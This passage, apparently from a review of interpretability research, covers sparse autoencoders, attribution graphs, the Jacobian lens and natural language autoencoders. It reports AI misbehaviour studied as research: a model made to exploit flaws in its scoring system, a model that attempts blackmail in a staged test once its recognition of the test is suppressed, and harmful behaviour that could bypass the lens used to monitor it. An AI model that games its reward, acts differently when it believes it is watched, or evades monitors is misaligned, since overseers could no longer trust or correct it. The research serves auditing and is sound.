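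Some of the loss can be fixed. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards. This reduced the damage to the language model by up to 44% and the error outside that direction by up to 34%, although in most models the second improvement was under 5%. Even with the remaining loss, the description may be useful. A tenth of GPT-4's training compute is still enough to train a capable model, and a description that accounts for such a model would be a large advance on having none. But nobody knows which abilities the description leaves out, and they might well be the rare and difficult ones, which an inspector has most reason to look for.

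### Good scores from untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good label score shows that a dictionary has found something the model learned. They fitted TopK autoencoders to trained Pythia models, which are open and have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, some were fully randomised, and some were the original models before their first training step. As a control, they also gave the trained models a fresh random vector in place of each token.

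The control scored near chance, as expected. In the largest model, however, label scores for dictionaries from the random copies overlapped with those from the trained model. The gap was wider in the small models, and Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer transformer had found that label scores separated trained from random models.

The likely explanation is that a random network scrambles its input but preserves the information in it. Each token occurs rarely, so the embeddings are already sparse, and an autoencoder can find entries that each fire on a single word. These entries get high scores because they are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random models the entries stayed tied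 to one or a few tokens. The autoencoders therefore found different things in the two kinds of model, but the average label score did not reflect this difference. This is a problem with the score more than with the autoencoders, but many claims about autoencoders relied on the score.

Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter control, which uses a real language model but keeps part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point throughout training. These dictionaries nearly matched ordinary ones on label scores (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits of the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

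The 0.8 rule leaves more room for learning than it seems to. A unit-length direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can still gain a perpendicular component of length 0.6, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature. In a stream of width 2,304, two random directions typically have a cosine of 0.02. These dictionaries were therefore far from random by the end of training. They show that the standard tests score a rough match almost as highly as a close one, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to recover the model's exact features.

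### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

The entries depend a lot on the size of the dictionary and on chance differences between training runs, which they shouldn't if they were the model's own features.

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one broad entry with several narrow ones, such as replacing an entry for mathematics with entries for algebra, geometry and statistics. In the extreme, an autoencoder could assign one entry to each training example, which would be perfectly sparse but useless for analysis. Algebra and mathematics can both be real concepts, and a larger dictionary may simply describe them in more detail, but then the number of entries reflects the level of detail the analyst chose as much as anything in the model.

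*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a more serious problem, called absorption. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can fold the "starts with S" direction into the entry for "short" and leave the general entry off. The reconstruction is just as good and uses one active entry instead of two, but the general entry now fails to fire on an apparently arbitrary set of words. Someone using that entry to monitor a model would miss those cases without knowing it. One response is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which must reconstruct the stream from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole. This makes it harder for narrow entries to absorb broad ones.

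Training runs that differ only in their random starting values also give different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that two such runs on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their entries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. An entry recurred in another run about 75% of the time on average, and most entries recurred either nearly always or almost never. The unstable entries fired less often and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. The unstable entries from different runs also occupied roughly the same region of the stream, as if each autoencoder had drawn different axes in the same space.

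Delisle and Tan found that the entries a model relies on most seem less likely to recur in another run than entries picked at random. They ranked entries by how much the model's performance drops when each one is removed. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random entries.

The proposed explanation is again the dominant direction. An autoencoder can write a large vector along one direction as a single entry, or as several entries that each lean towards it and whose sideways parts cancel. TopK favours neither, so each run learns a different set of leaning entries. Removing one breaks the cancellation and does great damage, which makes a meaningless entry look vital. An L1 penalty favours the single entry because it needs less total activation. Two entries that are each 45 degrees from the direction need a combined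 activation of 14.1 to produce a vector of length 10, while an aligned entry needs 10. In the experiments, dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed on 95% to 100% of their top 50 entries.

The two studies are compatible, since these leaning entries make up only about 1% of a dictionary and hardly affect Gerasimov and colleagues' averages. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 entries recurred in the affected models, but the share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. The fix therefore makes most of the top entries reproducible, while much of the dictionary still depends on chance.

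### Simpler tools

An imperfect dictionary would still be useful if it helped people detect or change things in models better than simpler methods do, but the evidence on this is mostly disappointing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE entries with ordinary probes trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank when the ordinary probes could also combine information from many tokens. The survey doesn't conclude that all positive results were mistaken, because the studies differ in their models, selected entries and baselines.

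AxBench is the main benchmark for steering. A language model rates each steered answer on fluency, following the instruction and including the intended concept. Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Jørgensen and Hansen think this result underrates SAEs, because the benchmark relied on automatic labels and used the same steering strength for every entry. They chose entries by how well their activity matched users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the strength for each entry. With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than asking the model to include the concept.

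The weakness of this rebuttal is that Jørgensen and Hansen's method needs labelled examples, and the attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it needs none. Someone who already has labelled posts about baseball could train a probe on them. The subtitle of *Position* (2025) gives a better defence, urging researchers to use autoencoders to "discover unknowns". A dictionary may turn up a feature that nobody asked about, while a probe can only detect a concept someone chose in advance. Benchmarks that start from a known concept don't measure this kind of discovery.

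### Features that are not single directions

A dictionary may miss part of what is in the stream because that part has the wrong shape for it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote sentences that varied in one respect, such as the temperature or a person's age, and looked at the stream in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors formed smooth curves and surfaces, including the circle for days of the week that earlier studies had found. Colours lay on a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. The researchers then moved the stream vector step by step from the typical position for one value to the next, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's predictions changed smoothly along the way, so the curves affect what the model does.

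A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle, such as one formed by the days of the week, in more than one way. Activations can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point in the plane, and each point then uses up to two of them. It can also use seven directions, one for each day, with only one active at a time, which is sparser. This reconstructs the points well, but a list of directions labelled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on doesn't show that the days form a cycle.

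Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder and found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping entries that each covered part of a curve. Among the entries for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, with an entry labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the curve and one for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but someone reading them one at a time would not guess that they belong to one scale. Bhalla and colleagues partly rebuilt the curves by grouping entries whose activity was statistically linked. This method recovered the curves for temperature and colour, and also found an unexpected one that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

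They suggest that curved features explain many of the bad results above. Different runs could divide the same curve differently. Steering with one entry would push the stream off the curve, and a label for a single entry would not describe the whole curve. This explanation fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable entries share a stable region. It doesn't cover every case, since Delisle and Tan traced the worst instability among important entries to a single straight direction.

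The model also seems to compute with the curved shapes. Goodfire reported in May 2026 that Llama 3.1 8B contains a general-purpose addition module that works on circular representations of numbers. Numbers on a circle can be added by rotation, as when adding four hours to ten o'clock gives two o'clock. A dictionary that splits the circle into separate entries for numbers would describe the module's inputs and outputs but make the rotation hard to see.

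If features span several dimensions, a dictionary can represent each one with a block of directions. Fel, Kowal and Byun do this in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, limiting how many blocks are active while leaving the directions inside a block free to vary together. On artificial data made from known curves, their method recovered the shapes much better than a standard autoencoder. On the vision model DINOv3, a typical block used two to four of its 16 dimensions. There is no comparable count for language models, so it is not known how much of their residual stream has this form.

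However, not all of the missing part is curved. Engels and colleagues, cited by Delisle and Tan, found that a linear map can predict much of an autoencoder's error from the stream vector. If so, some of what the dictionary misses was easy to read, and the sparsity limit or the training kept it out.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A dictionary of the stream describes the state at one layer but not how the model gets from that state to the next. Transcoders are meant to fill this gap. A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, so an analyst can put it in the block's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, each entry reads the stream at one layer and helps predict the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and all later ones.

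In 2025 Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to trace individual answers. They replaced the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder's entries, and fixed the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt being studied. This makes everything between one entry and the next linear. The effect of entry *i* on entry *j* is *i*'s activation times a constant, which depends on how well the direction *i* writes matches the direction *j* reads. All the effects on an entry add up exactly to its input. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are input tokens, active entries, possible next words and the transcoder's errors. Its arrows show how much each node contributes to the others, and the error nodes show how much of the answer the transcoder leaves unexplained.

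The best-known example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph has a path from Dallas to a group of entries for Texas, and from there to Austin. To check this path, the researchers suppressed the Texas entries in the original model and put in those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the graph predicted the outcome of an intervention.

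The replacement model picked the same next word as the original for only about half of the researchers' prompts, and they judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter. Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph also can't explain why a head attended to particular positions. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a transcoder is a different kind of function from the block it replaces, so a graph of its entries may describe a way of computing the answer that the network's own weights don't use. The error nodes and interventions partly answer this objection because they can expose a bad explanation of a single prompt, but they don't show that the same explanation will hold on other inputs.

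### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq has also argued that a single dictionary of the stream may not exist even when every feature is a clean direction. His example is a model that stores a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. One part of the model reads the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while another reads the size direction to work out what fits through a door. Describing the vector by animals explains the first part well and the second badly, and describing it by attributes does the reverse. Using both lists counts everything twice. The solution is to decompose the weights, because they determine what each part of the model reads.

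Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues do this by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads the stream (or another vector inside the layer) along one direction, *V_c*, and writes along another, *U_c*. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A small auxiliary network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, so that few pieces are necessary at a time, and also requires the model's output to stay the same when the unnecessary pieces are partly or wholly removed.

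Removing any combination of the unnecessary pieces must leave the output unchanged. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both changes nothing but removing only one does, so the method has to count both as necessary. There are too many combinations to check them all, so the method samples some at random and also searches for the most damaging ones.

This condition also discourages splitting. If the method cut one mechanism into ten narrow pieces and marked only one as necessary at a time, some combinations would turn the other nine back on, and the output would be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the method between half and four times its normal number of pieces. It used 6,500 to 7,000 of them every time. In transcoders, the number of entries in use rose roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

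Applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method produced about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 were necessary for a typical token. When the other pieces were removed at random and to varying degrees, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, the level the model had reached after 27% of its training. When they were removed completely, the loss rose to the level reached after 8% to 12% of training. That is about the same as the 10% for GPT-4's autoencoder, but that autoencoder replaced a single layer, while this decomposition covers all the weights except the embedding and unembedding. The comparison is also rough because the models differ so much in size.

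The pieces helped explain some things that had been hard to explain with other methods. Many models have an attention head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, a single pair of pieces produced that behaviour across several heads. Removing the query half of the pair reduced attention to recent tokens in a way that removing other pieces did not. The researchers also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

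When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders for the same objective, the new method was no longer more accurate at a given sparsity, although it coped better with tests it had not been trained for. The decomposition also holds up only against a weak search for bad combinations. Its divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions had collapsed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but it is unsettled how robust a faithful decomposition should be. The model had only 67 million parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works on one large enough to do the things that make people want to inspect models.

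### Why a bad fit does not settle the question

Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of autoencoder on synthetic data with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each vector by adding up about 20 of them. They gave each autoencoder the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance. An analyst who had tried only BatchTopK could easily have concluded that the data had no features to find.

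This test is harsh because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference on a typical reading is about √(20/100), or 0.45, compared with 0.11 in the earlier example of a stream of width 4,096. The low scores therefore probably exaggerate how badly autoencoders do on real models. But when Korznikov and colleagues made some features much rarer than others, as in real text, even TopK found only 43% of the features, and the other three found 7% to 9%. The features found were almost all common ones, so a dictionary can look good on average while missing most of the rare features.

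*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that autoencoders, like other untangling methods, can find only the structure their assumptions allow. When a dictionary fits badly, the residual stream may have no readable structure, it may have structure that the autoencoder's design can't express, or training may have stopped at a poor solution. The size of the error doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

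The same reasoning makes it too easy to keep believing that the stream is readable, since there is always another design to try. The claim becomes testable when someone names a decomposition and states in advance what it should predict, as with the swap of Texas for California. A correct prediction shows that the model uses those entries on that prompt, even if the rest of the dictionary is poor. So far, such predictions have succeeded for small parts of large models, or larger parts of a very small one.

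## Reading the stream in words

The entries of a fitted dictionary have no labels, and the labels that language models write for them can score well even on an untrained network. But each row of a transformer's unembedding matrix is a direction already labelled with a token from the vocabulary. Some tools use these rows to turn a stream vector into a list of words, and one newer method trains a second language model to describe the vector in sentences.

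### The logit lens

Recall that the logit lens applies the model's last step to the stream vector from a middle layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens gives every token a probability, and the researcher reads the top few. It works well in late layers, where little processing remains, and usually gives noise in early ones. An early layer can store "basketball" along one direction, and later layers can then move it to the direction the unembedding reads. For example, in a stream with two coordinates, layer 20 might write "basketball" along (0, 1) while the unembedding's row for that word is (1, 0). The inner product is 0, so the logit lens doesn't detect the word, even though later layers will use it.

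*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) shows this in one of Anthropic's Claude models. The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 by depth, regardless of how many the model has. When the answer to a question is "red" and the unstated intermediate step is Mars, the logit lens finds both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

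One fix is the tuned lens, a linear map plus a constant, fitted at each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts the output too well to be useful here, because on the same question it gives "red" from layer 38 onward, crowding out Mars. In the early layers its linear part barely changes the vector, and its advantage over the logit lens comes from the constant, which is the same for every input.

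### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues instead measure what the later layers do to a small change. Add a small vector δ to the stream at layer ℓ and position *t*. The later layers are nonlinear, but if δ is small enough, the change in the final stream at the same or a later position *t′* is approximately

$$\Delta h_{\mathrm{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

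The fraction is the Jacobian, a *d*-by-*d* matrix of derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final stream changes with one coordinate at layer ℓ. Multiplying by the unembedding then shows which words a change at layer ℓ makes more likely.

The Jacobian is different for every text, because it depends on what the model is doing with the information at the time. To isolate what a direction generally disposes the model to say, the researchers average over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

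$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the logit lens with this one matrix put in:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If *J* leaves every vector unchanged, this method is the same as the logit lens. In the two-coordinate example, *J* would turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), and "basketball" would score 1 instead of 0. The researchers usually stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

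The average includes later positions because models often retrieve a fact long before they need it. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, for example, the model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to come next. This example is from *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an invited review by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda points out that when the average covers only the current position, the J-lens does only slightly better than the logit lens on Anthropic's numerical tests.

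Nanda also explains why a derivative works better than a fitted map. A fitted map learns everything that tends to follow from a concept, including what later layers compute from it. A derivative measures the effect of a very small increase in the concept, which is too small to trigger that computation.

The J-lens relies on an average over unrelated texts that is valid only for tiny changes, so it may not describe a whole stream vector well and has to be judged by its results. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked the word for this step higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did on all six sets, though only modestly higher than the logit lens on two-step factual questions. On those questions, removing the J-lens direction for the word changed the model's output about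 twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. Averaging over as few as ten texts was enough for the J-lens to beat both. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is reasonable for a tool meant to show what the stream holds now.

### The J-space

Each row of *W_U J_ℓ* is a direction in the stream that belongs to one token, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than coordinates, so these vectors can together span the whole stream, and any stream vector can be written as a mixture of them in many ways. They single out a special part of the stream only if the number allowed in a mixture is small. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space at a layer as the set of vectors of the form

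$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where *v_i* is the J-lens vector for token *i*, *S* is the set of tokens used and *k* is usually at most 25. A greedy search finds a close mixture for a given stream vector, and whatever the mixture misses counts as outside the J-space. This resembles a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, except that the entries come with labels and nobody trained them to rebuild the stream.

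The J-space holds a small share of the stream. Its mixtures explained at most 10% more of the variance than mixtures of the same number of random directions. Typically, about 25 J-lens vectors were active at once, but they represented fewer separate ideas. For example, after the model had read only the word "shark", the lens already listed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the researchers gave the model long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point across all layers, and only one or two at a single layer.

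The lens gives meaningful words only between about layer 38 and layer 92. Before that the readout is mostly noise, and after it the top word is just the next token. A test that doesn't use the lens also showed a change around layer 38. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings. In early layers the stream reflected both countries in proportion to the blend, but from around layer 38 it represented one or the other.

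### Counting to five

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", and it counted to five. To read the model's state at a given position and layer, they multiplied the stream vector there by that layer's *J*, normalised the result, multiplied it by the unembedding and sorted the scores. Repeating this for each position and layer gives a grid of words.

The grid contained "counting", and also "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" appeared near the top until the last few layers, where the next number replaced them.

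"Halfway" is the more impressive finding because it suggests that the model tracks its progress without writing it down. "Consciousness" is weaker evidence of introspection because the prompt had asked for it. In another of the paper's experiments, mentioning a concept in the prompt put it at the top of the lens on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little, so "consciousness" may have appeared by association.

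A related example is harder to explain that way. The researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next fragment of "crookedly". Nine is an intermediate result that doesn't appear in the prompt.

### Swapping and suppressing words

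A word in the lens might only reflect a computation that happens elsewhere. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word for another. They measured how much of each word's J-lens vector the stream contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the stream alone:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The two columns of *V* are the J-lens vectors. Its pseudoinverse, *V⁺*, recovers the two amounts *c* from the stream, and σ swaps those amounts. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model normally answers 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6, although neither name was in the prompt.

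On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new intermediate step 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swaps could also work if the vector for "spider" contained a little of "8", but then swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer directly should take effect at the same layers. The intermediate swap typically took effect about 17% earlier.

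The researchers also built a vector for each intermediate step without the lens, by averaging the stream over prompts that imply that step and subtracting the average over all the steps. The J-space part of this vector held only 10% to 15% of its variance, yet swapping only that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest of the vector changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when they held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values.

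Arithmetic gives the most specific result. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) the most likely answer, while replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) the most likely answer. Inserting the same number led to different answers, so the swap can't simply have pushed the model towards a particular word.

To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, sparing those for words the model was already likely to say next. In the heaviest version of the test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on summarising, translating, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. The model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging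 whether a sentence is grammatical and finding answers in a passage, and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed little.

Difficulty may explain part of this pattern, since many of the tasks that survived only require picking or copying a short answer. Two results suggest it isn't the whole explanation. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. With a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" led the model to name the language as French and give Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

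### Descriptions in sentences

A J-lens readout is a ranked list of words. A natural language autoencoder describes a stream vector in a few short paragraphs. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, it consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the stream vector in place of one token's embedding, inside a prompt that asks for an explanation, and writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one being studied, reads that text and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimizes

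$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)$$

where *V* is the verbalizer, *z* its text and *R* the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer chooses discrete words, which block the gradient, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. Both models first practise on summaries written by Claude, because in some early runs without this step the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

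After this practice the reconstructions explain about 30% to 40% of the variance in the stream vectors, and after full training 60% to 80%. These figures aren't comparable with the much smaller share that the J-space holds, because the reconstructor is itself a large language model. It may be able to produce roughly the right vector from a description of the passage, even if the text doesn't name the parts that the original model computes with. The percentages also don't show what is in the 20% to 40% left unexplained after full training.

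The researchers checked whether the verbalizer was passing the reconstructor a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction, so the meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

These descriptions often get details wrong. Given text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such false claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference wasn't reliable enough to check individual claims. All these tests used claims about the text, which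 a reader can verify. The error rate is unknown for claims about what the model believes or intends, which can't be checked this way.

The descriptions have still led to discoveries that other evidence supports. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and then found such examples in the data. Editing the descriptions can also change the model's behaviour. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written couplet, reconstructed the stream from both versions, and added the difference to the original stream. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme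 and most often used "mouse" or "house". Some of the new lines were garbled, though, and the researchers put the success rate at about half.

In another test, automated agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. With a natural language autoencoder, agents could discover this without seeing any training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't help. The text from another natural language autoencoder, trained at a later layer, did not mention the scoring system, so the result depends on choosing the right layer.

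Natural language autoencoders take a lot of compute. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator one tool or the other and scored it on 18 claims about six transcripts. The tools did about equally well on four transcripts, but the J-lens did much worse on the other two. The correct answers came from the study of natural language autoencoders, which probably favoured the autoencoders.

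### Replication and outside review

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the J-lens work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 texts. Nanda reports that the core claims replicated and is persuaded that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results, which the J-lens reads approximately, but the individual results were more mixed. Reading and swapping intermediate words worked on multilingual prompts. Swaps weakly changed what the model reported it was thinking of, and the division into bands of layers was visible but less clean. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, though Nanda says the cause could be experimenter error or the weaker model.

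On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. This is expected if the intermediate word's direction merely resembles the answer's, an explanation Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. This is plausible, but the strongest evidence for intermediate steps, the swaps on two-step questions, still comes from Anthropic's own models.

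Nanda is also sceptical of one result that matters for safety. When Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space during a staged scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They infer that recognising the test had kept the model from blackmail. Nanda thinks this is probably part of the explanation, but notes that the edit may also just stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, which would change what it writes afterwards. Nanda would use the lens to suggest explanations, then use other methods to confirm them.

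In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with the global neuronal workspace, a theory they helped develop as neuroscientists. In that theory, a few pieces of information at a time become available to many specialised processes in the brain. They see the same role in the J-space, because its contents are reportable, limited in number and usable for many tasks. They also note that the brain's workspace sustains its contents through feedback loops, which are largely absent in a transformer, and that it has dedicated neurons in their theory, while the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else. This second difference means that no block of coordinates can be set aside as the readable part of the stream. The comparison is about function, and Anthropic's *A global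 workspace in language models* (2026) says that the results don't settle whether Claude is conscious.

Both methods are now easier to test. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, added natural language autoencoders in May and the J-lens in July, and announced an improved "J++" lens in October.

### What the words leave out

A readable J-space doesn't make the rest of the stream readable, and some of the model's computation happens in the rest. Claude keeps track of how many characters are in a line so it can break lines at the right width. While it was continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the count in both cases, so a word missing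 from the lens may still stand for something the model is using.

In the arithmetic example, swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues drew an attribution graph with J-lens vectors as its nodes, most of the influence on the answer ran through the remainder, which those vectors don't capture. The remainder may be mostly routine, since the sparse autoencoder features least aligned with the J-space mostly track syntax and formatting. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour, practised often enough, could also become automatic and bypass the J-space. They recommend the lens as one tool for monitoring but don't consider it sufficient.

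The lens can also show only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this by computing a separate direction for each of about 12,700 common words from the stream vectors at points where the word was about to appear. This worked much better for long words, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes gave the answer too early, and someone still has to choose the words in advance.

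The concepts the lens can name depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's tokenizer has single tokens for some Chinese phrases that take several English words, such as "what does it mean". Nanda, Blank and Bhatia found these phrases in the lens's output for ambiguous sentences. When they pushed the stream away from these phrases, the model became less likely to notice a pun or continue a rhyme. The prompts were hand-picked and the result is preliminary, but English-centred models may have similar concepts that the lens can't name because no single token expresses them.

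Even when every word is right, the list doesn't show how the words fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three. The match between the stream and the vocabulary is also a by-product of training, and the architecture does not require it. Nanda expects it could weaken in models trained heavily to reason in vectors instead of written text, because their internal directions could drift away from anything with a clear counterpart in human language.

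## Audits of individual neurons

The lenses and natural language autoencoders read a stream vector after many components have written to it. Researchers can instead study the components themselves. Neurons are the easiest to study because each one always adds a multiple of the same vector. The software that runs the model can record every activation, so if you know what makes a neuron fire and what its vector does to later layers, you can tell what it contributed without decoding the stream.

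Even a complete account of the neurons would leave out attention, which makes half of the updates to the residual stream. It would also list the neurons' contributions separately, while each later layer reads only their sum.

### Gates and poles

Most recent models have gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the stream vector *h* and multiplies them, after passing one through a function called SiLU:

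$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *g* and *u* are learned vectors and *a* is the activation. The first factor works as a gate, which is 2.86 when *g·h* is 3 but only −0.14 when *g·h* is −3. If *u·h* is 2, the activation is about 5.7 in the first case and −0.3 in the second. Since *u·h* can be negative, a neuron with an open gate can add its vector to the stream or subtract it.

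Researchers call the two signs of a neuron's activation its poles and describe each pole separately, which affects the counts in an audit. If a neuron activates positively on recipes and negatively on tax law, each pole responds to one topic, although the neuron as a whole responds to two unrelated ones.

### The older verdict

The current debate began on 15 October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay rejects a view that Cammarata had helped establish. In 2020, Cammarata and others described a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 Google image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

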